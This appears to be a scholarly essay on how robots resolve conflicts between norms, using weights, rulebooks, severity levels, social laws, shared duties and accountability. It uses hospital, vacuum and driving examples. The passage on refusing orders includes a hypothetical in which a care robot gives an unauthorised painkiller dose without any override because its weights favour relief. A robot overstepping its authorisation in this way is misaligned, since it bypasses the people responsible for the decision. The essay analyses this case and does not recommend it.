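This is a conflict between norms, since the robot can keep either one but not both. If the robot also had to deliver twenty other residents' pills by six o'clock, staying to comfort this one would put a norm in conflict with a goal. If the care home required a physician to answer every call for pain relief within fifteen minutes, circumstances would make that norm impossible to keep today, whatever the robot did.

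A conflict between a norm and a goal is the easiest of these to handle with expected utility. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, score a plan by adding up the values of the goals it achieves and subtracting a penalty for each norm it breaks. In their example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake, where running a hospital is worth 25 and requires a water supply. If the agent detects poison in the water, it must stop distribution for two units of time, and the penalty for breaking this norm is 10. Suppose that stopping would mean giving up the hospital. The plan that keeps the poisoned water flowing then scores 25 − 10 = 15 and the plan that stops it scores 0, so whether the method picks the right plan depends on whether 10 is the right penalty.

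*Springdrift* (2026), which describes a system for running agents based on language models, deals with impossible norms through an axiom that gives them no force. But a physician who can't answer within fifteen minutes might still answer within an hour, which is better than two. Weights, priorities and severity levels can all be used to keep such a norm in force and account for how badly the robot breaks it.

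### Paying to suspend a norm

In standard deontic logic, a single conflict between norms makes every action obligatory. If the robot ought to give the dose and ought not to give it, then it ought to do both. This is a contradiction, and a contradiction implies every statement, so the robot also ought to do anything else, such as throw away all the medicine. Logicians can block this "explosion" by weakening the logic. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, instead work out the best a robot can do in a Markov decision process, where its actions may not have the results it intends.

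The obvious method is to join all the norms into one temporal-logic formula and find the policy most likely to satisfy it. This method cannot rank policies when none can keep every norm, because they all satisfy the formula with probability zero. A robot that breaks one norm for a second then scores the same as one that breaks every norm all day.

Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot suspend norms at a price:

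1. The designers give each norm a weight.
2. At every step, the robot chooses an ordinary action and also chooses, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it.
3. If the robot suspends a norm, the automaton that tracks the norm ignores that step, and the robot pays the norm's weight. The price falls by 1 percent with each step into the future.
4. The robot follows the policy with the lowest expected total price.
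5. After each step, it reconsiders which norms to count as suspended earlier, in the light of what has happened since.

Ordinary goals can then decide between actions that do equally well on the norms.

They tested this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. Its norms are to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to interrupt someone who is talking (5), to avoid damage to itself (200), and not to injure people or let them be injured (40,000). With only the cleaning norm, full compliance was impossible, because the person kept making messes and the robot had to recharge. The robot suspended the norm now and then to charge, which saved it from running flat and never cleaning again. Three other scenarios brought norms into conflict:

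| Scenario | Cost of each option | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle would damage the robot but dries up in three steps | Wait: 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.97. Vacuum: 200 | Wait, and clean the other room if it needs it |
| Broken glass lies on the floor, and the robot cannot warn the person | Leave it for one step: 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. Vacuum: 200 | Vacuum and accept the damage |
| Broken glass lies on the floor, and the person is on the phone | Warn and leave the glass: 103.96. Vacuum: 200 | Interrupt the call and leave the glass |

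These choices are sensible, but the last one depends on an arbitrary discount factor. Interrupting has an expected cost of only 3.96. The other 100 is the cost of leaving the room dirty for ever, 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + .... With a discount factor of 0.995 instead of 0.99, that sum would be 200, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Discounting is meant to keep the totals finite, but here it also determines whether the robot leaves the glass on the floor. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that whether later violations should count for less is debatable.

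The method also becomes slow as the number of norms grows. With ten norms, the robot must consider 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of kept and suspended norms for each ordinary action. It must also know the probabilities in advance.

Weighted counting remains in use in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026), which gives specific norms higher weights than the general norms they qualify and also uses weights to handle contrary-to-duty obligations. When several norms interact, designers still have to find weights that produce the priorities they want.

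### Rulebooks

Designers can also rank norms without saying how much each one is worth. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy did this for its self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that scores how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might score the time spent above the limit, and a collision rule the energy transferred to human bodies. The car can therefore still minimise the violation when it can't comply.

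Some rules rank above others, some rank equally, and some pairs have no ranking. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly.

Suppose robot A finds a linen trolley parked on its side of the corridor. Its top rule is not to get stuck there. Below that are two rules that nobody has ranked against each other: keep to your own side, and stay 50 centimetres away from obstacles. A has three options, with 1 marking a violation:

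| Option | Gets stuck | Leaves its side | Goes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the trolley | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Swing wide | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Squeezing past is better than stopping, because it does better on the top rule and no worse on the others. Swinging wide is also better than stopping, because not getting stuck matters more than keeping to one side. But the rulebook doesn't rank squeezing past against swinging wide. If the designers put distance above keeping to one side, A swings wide, and if they reverse that order, it squeezes past. When Censi and colleagues planned a car's route round a stationary vehicle, the two rankings produced the same two manoeuvres.

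Designers can complete a rulebook in stages by ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into one (for example as a weighted sum), or adding a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these steps reverses a preference the rulebook has already settled. A regulator could therefore fix the most important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. The company's own software had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They think public debate, rather than engineers, should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability.

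In one experiment, a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second cannot avoid hitting one of two vehicles that appear 12 metres ahead. With a single rule against collisions, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the vehicle there at a lower speed. If avoiding collisions that are its own fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, it stays in its lane and hits a vehicle that is driving the wrong way, at a higher speed but without being to blame.

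In *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, the ranking of norms can depend on context, so an ambulance on duty may rank progress above keeping to the correct side of the road. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) gives each vehicle its own partial ranking and looks for combinations of actions in which each vehicle's action is a best response to the others'.

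### Avoiding the gravest failures first

In *Decision Theoretic Norm-Governed Planning*, Gasparini, Norman and colleagues (2016) propose ranking norm violations by levels of severity, where one violation at a higher level is worse than any number at a lower level. If the penalty for leaking a "Top Secret" document were simply ten times the penalty for leaking a "Secret" one, ten Secret leaks would count as much as one Top Secret leak. They think ten Secret leaks are not as bad.

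Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017), in *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, apply this to a team guarding a harbour. A drone should watch the restricted area, and if it doesn't, a helicopter should. Somebody must intercept any unauthorised boat, or at least report it to headquarters. The drone should not reveal its position. Failing to intercept or report a boat is the gravest failure, followed by leaving the area unwatched. If the drone intercepts a boat while the helicopter keeps watch, the drone stops watching and reveals its position, which breaks two minor norms. This is still better than only reporting the boat, which breaks one graver norm.

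The planning method has five steps:

1. Compare the possible situations. One is better than another if the other breaks some norm that it keeps, and every norm that it alone breaks is less severe than one that the other alone breaks.
2. Sort the situations into levels, from 1 for the best to 15 for the worst.
3. Adjust each agent's plan in turn, with the others' plans fixed, so that the team is expected to reach the worst level as rarely as possible.
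4. Do the same for the next level without doing worse on the levels above it, and so on down. A faster version stops at the first level that the team can't avoid almost entirely.
5. Repeat until no agent can improve the result by changing only its own plan.

Adding up the levels would produce different choices. Suppose one plan passes through levels 1, 6 and 1, a second through 4, 4 and 1, and a third through 4, 3 and 3. The sums are 8, 9 and 10, so adding ranks the first plan best, even though it reaches the worst level. Comparing the worst levels first reverses the order and ranks the third plan best.

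A team that plans this way may break a minor norm before any conflict has arisen. In the hospital, robot C might take the last dock while its battery is still half full, because this lowers the chance that it will later run out of power in front of a resuscitation team.

Gasparini and colleagues ran the method 20 times in each of three simulated harbours. They also tried a shortcut that concentrates on the situations most likely to lead to grave violations. With three agents and three intruding boats, the shortcut and the faster version of step 4 together cut the average planning time from 7,609 seconds to 3,236, with no significant change in the quality of the plans. The plans were far better than random ones, though that is a weak comparison. The method doesn't guarantee the best plan.

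The method can also give odd results when nobody has ranked two norms by severity. If a team breaks both at the same moment, the situation gets a worse level than if it breaks one and then the other. The method therefore favours spreading the violations out, even though the team breaks each norm once either way. Gasparini and colleagues point this out and defend it, saying they want to limit the possible consequences of violations rather than the total sanctions.

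### The painkiller under each method

Suppose the care home gives each minute of severe pain a weight of 1 and an unauthorised dose a weight of 100. If the physician is two hours away, waiting has a weight of 120, so the robot gives the dose. If the physician were due back in 90 minutes, it would wait. If consent has strict priority, the robot waits however bad the pain gets. If relief has strict priority, it gives the dose even to spare the resident one minute of pain. If the two norms are unranked, neither option ranks above the other. Scheutz and Arnold suggest that relieving agony may outweigh the rule on consent, but don't say how much pain that would take.

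Critics object that weights put everything on one scale. In the example of the secret documents, an agent that adds up penalties would leak one Top Secret document to prevent eleven Secret leaks. The vacuum robot would make a similar trade, even though its penalty is 40,000 for an injury and only 100 for leaving a floor dirty for ever. A one-in-500 chance of an injury carries an expected penalty of 80, so the robot would accept that risk to avoid leaving the floor dirty.

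A defender of weights can answer that every cleaner accepts some tiny risk of injuring someone, and that larger weights would make the robot more careful. Large enough weights can also reproduce a strict ranking in a fixed setting, as with the penalties calculated for restraining bolts. This reply gets some support from the harbour experiments, where Gasparini and colleagues tested a version that replaced the levels with weights, each much larger than the next. That version took longer to compute plans in most cases, but the plans were not significantly worse.

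Strict priority has the opposite fault, since a trivial gain on a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. If a detour lowers the risk of a collision from two in a billion to one in a billion, a robot delivering urgently needed blood takes the detour, even if the blood arrives an hour late. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) deals with this by giving each rule a threshold. All plans with a risk below it count as equally good on that rule, so lower rules can decide between them.

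The paper's example is a car approaching people on a pavement at 15 metres per second. Avoiding collisions ranks first and keeping to the lane second. Traffic flow and comfort come last, with no ranking between them.

| Car's move | Chance of hitting someone | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | Slightly delays traffic |
| Brake hard | 0 | Stops traffic and jolts passengers |
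| Move over by one metre | 0 | Leaves the lane |

Gentle braking raises the risk of a collision because some pedestrians take it as a signal to cross. If the designers accept a 0.1 percent chance of a collision, the car keeps going. If they accept no risk, it brakes hard, or moves over if they also tolerate a metre's deviation from the lane. Wongpiromsarn concludes that the best option depends on how designers measure risk and how much they accept.

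A threshold helps only if some plan can meet it. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents a later algorithm that works down the rules in order. If any remaining plans meet a rule's threshold, the algorithm keeps them all. Otherwise it keeps only the plans that exceed the threshold by the least. In an emergency where every plan is too risky, a tiny gain on the top rule can therefore override all the rules below it again.

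Partial rankings avoid false precision, but they can leave a robot unable to choose between plans. Censi and colleagues regard the gaps in the ranking as useful freedom for whoever builds the car. The algorithm in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* closes the gaps by extending the partial ranking to a complete one, and any plan that is best under the complete ranking is also unbeaten under the original. Closing the gaps this way is harmless when a robot is passing a trolley, but in the painkiller case a programmer's choice of how to complete the ranking would determine whether a resident spends two hours in agony.

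The methods can also be combined. Rulebooks allow weighted sums among rules of equal rank. Kasenberg and Scheutz likewise propose applying priority first and using weights only to compare norms that priority leaves undecided, although their vacuum robot uses weights alone. For the hospital, a combination seems better than any one method. Keeping the corridor clear for a resuscitation team could rank at the top, with a threshold for small risks. Letting people out of the lift and keeping to the shared plan could rank below it and be weighted against each other, because staff would accept some trade-offs between them.

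### Refusing an order

A robot that puts one norm above another will sometimes have to refuse what someone asks. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, give the example of a nurse robot that a patient asks for a glass of water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. The robot should refuse and go to the second patient. They argue that a responsible refusal must come with reasons, and that people should be able to override some refusals but not others:

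| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger other people or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the robot | In an emergency |
| It would be unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It would be inefficient | In an emergency |

A user can accept a risk to themselves, but not on behalf of people nearby who have not agreed to it. To override a robot's refusal, the user must show that they have the authority and accept liability for the result. If the robot objects that the order would break a norm, the user must also understand the objection, and the two should discuss it before the robot gives way.

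*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that produces such reasons. The program answers "why" questions in ordinary English by comparing what the agent did with what would have happened if it had acted differently. The vacuum robot might explain that it interrupted the phone call because the person could otherwise have walked into broken glass.

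The table's most doubtful line covers unethical and illegal orders. Slavkovik and colleagues allow an override for such orders because they regard machines as tools that extend a person's will. But one of their examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails. Like people standing near a dangerous machine, the recipients of those emails have not agreed to anything, so the same argument should rule out an override.

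In the care home, neither the resident nor the nurse has authority over the medicine, though the resident could accept the risk of an early dose. Nobody in the building can override the robot's refusal unless the care home has named a deputy for the physician in advance. The robot might also give the dose without an override, because its weights favour relief. Slavkovik and colleagues transfer liability only to a person who overrides a refusal, so in that case it would not transfer to anyone. A care home that lets its robots suspend norms would have to decide beforehand who is responsible when they do.

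## Sharing rules and duties across a group of robots

A robot that ranks its norms can decide what to do when it cannot follow them all. Robots that act together also need their norms to be compatible. If two robots meet in a corridor and both follow a norm of giving way, each waits for the other and neither moves. Some norms also apply to the fleet as a whole, such as a duty to help a patient who has fallen, and someone then has to decide which robot acts and who is responsible for the result.

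### One law for the whole corridor

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, describe two extreme ways to keep robots from obstructing each other. One programmer could plan every robot's movements, but would have to rewrite the program whenever a robot joined or left. Or the robots could plan for themselves and settle each conflict by negotiating or by calling a central controller, which might receive a great many requests. A social law is a middle option that restricts all the robots in advance and lets each one plan freely within those restrictions. For example, if every robot keeps to the same side of the path, no two meet head-on, and they don't need to exchange messages.

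Suppose the hospital corridor has two lanes of four squares each, and the robots cannot detect one another. The law is that every robot keeps left and moves one square at each time step, in the direction of the arrow:

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North lane | → | → | → | ↓ |
| South lane | ↑ | ← | ← | ← |

All the robots travel round the same loop at the same speed, so no two are ever on the same square at once. Each can reach any square within seven steps, but reaching the square just behind it takes all seven, when one step back would have been enough. Shoham and Tennenholtz's loop snakes through every square of an n × n grid, so on a 100 × 100 grid, going back one square takes 9,999 steps.

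Robots that can detect their neighbours can do much better. For them, Shoham and Tennenholtz lay a network of one-way streets over the grid, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and further rules govern the blocks between the streets. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a journey that would take a robot t steps alone takes at most about t + 2n. A journey of 100 steps on the large grid therefore takes at most about 300. A simpler rule, such as giving way to whoever comes from the right, can fail. If four vehicles, such as three robots and a nurse's trolley, reach a crossing together, each has another on its right, so none moves.

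A law that prevents collisions may still be a bad one. For example, a ban on all movement would prevent every collision, but no robot could get anywhere. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore start from a set of states that every robot should be able to reach, such as being at the pharmacy, at the lift or at a dock. A law is useful if, for any two of these states, a robot has a lawful plan that is certain to take it from the first to the second, whatever the others lawfully do. Letting robots move as they like fails this test too, because one robot can park in another's way for ever. A stricter law makes the other robots more predictable but leaves each robot with fewer actions to plan with.

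Finding a useful law, or showing that none exists, is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed law quickly, but in the worst case the known methods for finding one take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Even the small corridor has 28 combinations of a square and a move, counting staying put as a move. A law could allow or forbid each one, so there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible laws. Designers have to search for a law only once, before the robots start work. The search also becomes much easier if a robot's state divides into a few parts, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part.

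Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, prefer whichever useful law restricts the robots least, because a robot can then adapt to new tasks without disturbing the others. Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas (2020), in *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS*, automate the search for laws that stop agents from interfering with one another.

### Norms that take turns

A law that depends only on the present situation has the same weakness as a reward without memory. Suppose only one dock is working, and A and C ask for it at the same moment. Whichever robot charges then makes its next delivery, comes back and asks again, so the same situation keeps recurring. A fixed norm for this situation can take three forms:

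- It forbids the dock to serve A, so A never charges.
- It forbids the dock to serve C, so C never charges.
- It forbids neither, so the dock may serve A every time.

None of these guarantees that both robots will charge. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016) prove this in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, using an equivalent case of one supplier and two customers. They solve the problem by giving the norm its own state, which changes as events unfold. In the simplest version the state records whose turn it is, and in another it is a queue in order of arrival. Both versions guarantee that every request eventually succeeds.

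The extra flexibility makes norms harder to design. Deciding whether any such changing norm achieves a given objective is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. In the worst case, the norm also needs an exponential number of states.

A newcomer may not be able to tell which norm is in force. Suppose the hospital hires a fourth robot, D, whose makers know that the docks use either a rota or a queue. If every robot asks again as soon as it has charged, both norms serve the robots in the same order, and D cannot tell them apart by watching. D can find out by cancelling its request and asking again, since it then goes to the back of a queue but keeps its place in a rota. The hospital could instead change the rota so that it serves every second robot, and D would then recognise the norm however it behaved. Huang and colleagues show that it is easy to compute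 whether a newcomer will recognise the norm whatever it does, but much harder to compute whether some particular behaviour would reveal it.

### Tying roles to robots

A social law in its simplest form applies to every robot alike, but many hospital norms apply to whoever holds a certain job. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, therefore write norms for roles and assign the roles to particular robots separately. What they call an institution consists of roles, actions, objects and norms. One norm for the hospital could be

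must(responder, attends, patient)

Another kind of norm sets the minimum and maximum number of agents that may hold a role. Here the hospital could require exactly one responder.

The next step is "grounding", which links each part of the institution to something real. Tomic and colleagues give the example of children playing football in a meadow. Two trees become the goalposts, one child becomes the goalkeeper, and kicking the ball counts as attacking. A team of robots could play under the same norms with a different grounding. In the hospital, robot B could be the responder, and "stop beside the patient and call a nurse" could count as attending. When B goes to charge, the hospital reassigns the role to C without changing the norm. A robot from another manufacturer can also take the role if it has a suitable behaviour.

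In this framework, each agent holds only one role at a time. If the hospital also required a lift marshal, a blood courier and a meal carrier, it would need a fourth robot.

### Splitting a correction between two robots

In an open space without lanes, two robots on a collision course can share the work of avoiding each other. Jur van den Berg and colleagues developed the best-known method, reciprocal collision avoidance, in work that began in 2008:

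1. Each robot measures the other's position and velocity.
2. It works out whether they will collide within a set time if both carry on.
3. If so, it finds the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent the collision.
4. It makes half of this change and relies on the other robot to make the other half in the opposite direction.
5. It repeats the calculation several times a second.

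The robots need no messages, because both calculate the same change from their own measurements. Suppose A and B are each 60 centimetres wide and heading straight for each other, and their fronts will meet in three seconds. By then they need to be 60 centimetres apart sideways, so they have to separate at 20 centimetres per second. Each moves aside at 10 centimetres per second and covers 30 centimetres. If each made the whole correction instead, both would soon have far more room than they needed. They would steer back towards their original lines, be on a collision course again and swerve repeatedly as they moved down the corridor. When two robots meet exactly head-on, passing on the left and on the right are equally good, so they still need a rule for which side to take.

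The 1972 international rules for preventing collisions at sea often give different duties to two vessels that meet. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its right is the give-way vessel and must keep clear, early and by an obvious margin. The other is the stand-on vessel and must hold its course and speed, so that the give-way vessel can predict where it will be. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, both must turn right.

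### When one party does not comply

Suppose A meets a visitor who is pushing a trolley as wide as B and keeps straight on. If A makes only its half of the correction, it moves 30 centimetres and hits the trolley. Repeating the calculation helps, but may not be enough. If A recalculates once a second and still expects the visitor to do half, it moves 10 centimetres in the first second, 12.5 in the next and 18.75 in the last, for a total of 41.25 centimetres, nearly 19 too few. Recalculating more often would reduce the shortfall but leave the sharpest swerve until last. The hospital could program A to split corrections only with robots it recognises, and to make the whole correction for everyone else.

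The maritime rules contain a contrary-to-duty obligation for this situation. The stand-on vessel may act as soon as it is clear that the other vessel is not giving way, and it must act once the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. It should avoid turning left towards a vessel on its left, because that vessel might give way late and turn into the same water.

A fallback of this kind works only if there is time to carry it out. Suppose A must give way to B where the corridor meets the lift lobby, and A needs two seconds to stop. A could start braking as late as two seconds before the crossing and still obey, so B can't be sure before then that A has failed. If B can stop in 1.5 seconds, it has half a second to notice and react. If B has a heavy load and needs 2.5 seconds, it can't stop in time. The requirement to act early solves this. If A has to start braking four seconds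 before the crossing, even the loaded B has 1.5 seconds to notice that A hasn't and react.

The best rule can therefore depend on how many people and robots follow it. Suppose the hospital is choosing between two rules for the crossing. Under the fast rule, the stand-on party keeps going at full speed and has no fallback. A crossing is worth 10 if the other party gives way and −100 if they collide. Under the cautious rule, everyone slows down enough to stop in time. A crossing is then worth 7 even if one party ignores the rule, because the other can stop. If a share c of the give-way parties comply, the fast rule has an expected value of

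10c − 100(1 − c) = 110c − 100

The fast rule is worth 10 with full compliance, which is better than the cautious rule, but it is worth −1 with 90 percent compliance. It beats the cautious rule only if more than about 97.3 percent of give-way parties comply. Expected-utility theory handles this choice well, as long as designers estimate the compliance rate c from how people behave instead of assuming that it is 1.

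The loop in the corridor is even more fragile. It was designed for robots that can't detect one another, so if one robot's battery dies, the robot behind drives into it at the next step. Shoham and Tennenholtz assume every agent obeys the law, and end by asking how vulnerable a society would be to agents that don't.

Some agents may break a law because they benefit from doing so. Tennenholtz (1998) notes that we can assume agents will obey a law when its designer also controls them, but that agents from different designers might find some laws irrational to follow. A law is stable if no agent gains by breaking it while the others keep it. "Keep left" is stable because a robot that keeps right on its own gets stuck. "Join the queue for the dock" is unstable because a robot that pushes in charges sooner, so the hospital needs sanctions unless something physically prevents robots from pushing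 in.

### "Someone must help"

A patient falls in the corridor while all three robots are nearby. None of them can lift a person, but any one could stop beside the patient, call a nurse and keep traffic away. One robot is enough, and three would block the way for staff.

The hospital has a norm that someone must help. In standard deontic logic, this is O(A helps ∨ B helps ∨ C helps), which means that at least one robot helps in every acceptable world. But only A helps in some acceptable worlds, only B in others, and only C in others. Since no single robot helps in all of them, "A must help" is false, and so are "B must help" and "C must help". If all three drive past, the fleet has broken its norm but no robot has broken a norm of its own, so a normative supervisor that checks each robot separately would record no violation.

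If the robots run the same program on the same information, they all reach the same conclusion. A program that says "go if a patient needs help" sends all three, and one that says "carry on if another robot can help" sends none. Team reasoning doesn't settle the matter, because three combinations of actions tie for best. The robots could choose at random. If each goes with probability 1/3, which gives the best chance of sending exactly one, the results are:

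| Robots that go | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Exactly one | 44% |
| Two or three | 26% |

Robots with different owners have a further reason to hold back. Suppose each owner values help for the patient at 10 and loses 2 if its own robot stops to help. A robot that helps then gets 8. If each robot stays away with probability q, a robot that stays away gets 10 unless both others do too, so it gets 10(1 − q²) on average. The two choices are equally good when q² = 0.2, or q is about 0.447, and no robot then gains by changing how often it helps. All three stay away with probability q³, or about 9 percent. For two robots, the same calculation gives 4 percent. Adding a third possible helper more than doubles the chance that nobody helps, even though each robot maximises its expected utility given what the others do.

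People behave similarly, though perhaps for other reasons. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané staged an epileptic seizure over an intercom. While it lasted, 85 percent of participants who thought nobody else could hear it went for help, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

Roles can turn the group's duty into a duty for one robot. If B is the responder, the norm about responders applies to B, and A and C can carry on. The robots don't have to discuss who should go when the patient falls, but this only works if B can get there. If B is stuck in the lift, no other robot has the duty unless the hospital has also named a deputy.

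An ordering adapts better to the situation. The hospital could send the nearest available robot, with ties going to the robot whose name comes first in the alphabet. But the robots have to agree on which is nearest. Suppose A estimates that it is 10 metres away and B is 12, while B estimates that it is 9 metres away and A is 11. Each calculates that it is the nearest, so both go. If the errors are reversed, each calculates that the other is nearer, so neither goes.

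If the robots can communicate, the first to notice the fall can claim the job, and the others stand down when they receive its message. If the message gets lost, a second robot comes too, which is a much smaller problem than nobody coming. The greater danger is that a robot claims the job and then fails to arrive, so the others need a time limit, after which the next robot in the order sets off.

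The rule "someone must help" can still create duties for each robot, though not a duty to help the patient directly. Each robot must check whether another has claimed the job, claim it if none has, and take over if the robot that claimed it fails. A supervisor can check these duties separately for each robot, so if the patient is left on the floor, it can find out which robot broke its duty.

### Measuring who limited whom

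Even when nobody gets hurt, a robot may have affected what others could do. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure this effect. To find how far robot A is responsible for a patient's path, the method works as follows:

1. Take all the accelerations the patient could choose over a short period, and measure how many of them avoid a collision, given what everyone else did. Call the result V(actual).
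2. Replace A's move with the one that people would normally expect of it, leave everyone else's the same, and measure again. Call this V(expected).
3. Compute A's score:

score = (V(expected) − V(actual)) / V(expected)

A score of 1 means A left the patient no safe move. A score of 0 means A left as much room as the expected move would have, and a negative score means it left more. George and colleagues cut scores off at −1 and add a tiny number to the denominator so the formula still works when V(expected) is zero.

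In the main example, a robot makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path and the pedestrian slows down. Both are expected to keep the same speed and direction. If the pedestrian would have had 100 safe options had the robot done so, but has only 70 after the U-turn, the robot scores (100 − 70)/100 = 0.3. The pedestrian scores −0.1 because slowing down gives the robot 10 percent more safe options than it would have had if the pedestrian had kept going as expected.

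An agent can score lower by speeding up than by slowing down, contrary to the intuition that faster is ruder. In another case, two agents were on crossing paths. One scored 0.1 when it slowed down, because it stayed in the other's way for longer, and −0.2 when it sped up and got out of the way. The score also doesn't depend on luck. George and colleagues placed an agent between two others, one coming up from behind and one cutting across in front. The outer agents scored 0.2 and 0.1 whether the middle agent hit the one behind, hit the one in front or escaped.

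The score depends heavily on which move is taken as the norm. George and colleagues scored a head-on meeting between one agent and a pair under several norms. Agents that held their course got positive scores when the norm was to yield, but zero, by definition, when the norm was to hold course. Someone therefore has to choose the norm before anyone can compute a score, as with the forbidden pairs and the redescribed outcomes in the last-dock case. A robot that follows a bad norm exactly also scores zero, even if it leaves a patient very little room.

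The measure also misses some harms that robots cause together. Suppose a patient is standing still and A and C close in from both sides, so that either robot alone would leave the patient no safe move. If the calculation replaces A's move with the expected one, the patient still has no safe move because of C. V(expected) and V(actual) are therefore both zero, and A scores 0. C scores 0 for the same reason, even though the two robots have trapped the patient together. George and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such cases need a measure of group responsibility.

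### Scoring individuals, pairs and groups separately

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose separate scores for three levels of norms. Individual norms, such as a speed limit, apply to one agent. Pairwise norms, such as rules about the distance between agents, apply to two. Collective norms, such as avoiding deadlock, apply to the group. The total violation is the sum over all agents, all pairs and the group, so it can be high even when every agent has kept its individual norms. A filter then adjusts each agent's intended move, balancing the size of the change against the violations it prevents.

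They have tested this only in a small simulation, in which four agents crossed a shared space to reach their own goals. These are the averages over 200 runs:

| Norms in the filter | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| Individual | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Individual and pairwise | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| All three | 2.4% | 91.5% |

The large drop in the third row is unsurprising, since the pairwise norm in this test was a ban on getting too close. The collective norm penalised deadlocks, but Batzorig and colleagues don't report how many occurred, and the agents completed slightly fewer tasks with this norm than without it. The test therefore gives little evidence about the collective level. It also doesn't compare the filter with rival methods or use physical robots.

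The proposal also leaves open how the agents should divide responsibility for the pairwise and collective scores. For pairs, they could use reciprocal avoidance or the give-way rule. For a collective norm, the hospital could use roles, an ordering or messages, as it did for the fallen patient.

### Giving an account

A score doesn't explain why something went wrong or how to prevent it. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) argue that software agents should be able to take part in discussing these questions. They describe accountability as a relationship in which one party can require another to explain and justify what it did. In the first of three phases, the account-giver reports what happened. The account-taker then asks questions and may challenge the answers. Finally, the account-taker reaches a judgement and chooses a remedy, such as fixing the failure,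 compensating someone, imposing a sanction or changing a rule.

Suppose the fallen patient waited ten minutes for help, and the nurse in charge asks why. C reports that it stood down because B had claimed the job, and B reports that its battery died on the way. When the nurse asks why C didn't take over, it answers that it had no rule about how long to wait. Neither robot broke a norm, but the nurse now knows that the fleet needs a time limit.

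In a fictional example by Cranefield and Oren, robots bring supplies to an earthquake zone. One of them makes way for a rescue robot, meets an obstacle that wasn't on its map and arrives hours late. When the human operator asks why it hadn't requested a new aerial survey, it cites a norm that allows such requests only if the map is at least a day old. Its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and postpones the drones' maintenance so that they can survey more often. A few days later, several drones stop working. The operator has to account for this to a supervisor, who introduces a rule that operators must consult a technician before reducing maintenance. The example shows that both people and robots can have to account for their actions, and that fixing one failure can cause another.

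Cranefield and Oren also argue that accountability should depend on whether performance was good enough, not whether it was the best possible. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes and takes 25, the passenger has no complaint, even though 20 was possible. By this standard, a delivery robot could fall short of the maximum expected utility on every trip and never have to account for it, as long as its deliveries arrived within the agreed time.

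The paper sets out a research programme and doesn't include a working system. Its open problems include how much a robot should record, how it can shorten the record to something a busy nurse can use, and when an inquiry is worth holding. Another is how to stop each inquiry from adding rules for everyone when only one robot needs them.

Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, argues that robots can't be accountable. Suppose, for example, that two robots lift a piano onto a truck. They adjust to each other and neither could do it alone, but they have no intentions, and people programmed the purpose into them, so Miller calls this a "joint doing" rather than a joint action. By repeating such tasks, robots can fill simple organisational roles, such as moving and storing furniture in a warehouse, but they can't fill institutional roles, such as doctor or police officer.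 The rights and duties of those roles are partly moral, and robots can't recognise moral considerations or act for their sake. Therefore, only a robot's operators, designers and owners can be accountable for what it does.

Miller argues that engineers can at best give a robot measurable stand-ins for moral concepts. A ban on killing innocent people might become a ban on firing at anyone without a weapon or a uniform, which would fail when a combatant hid both. Stand-ins work better for conventions such as driving on one side of the road. By this argument, the robots can follow the keep-left rule reliably, but the worst-off norm requires more care, because robots that rank patients by an urgency score will serve the wrong one first whenever the score is wrong. Miller limits these claims to present robots and their near successors.

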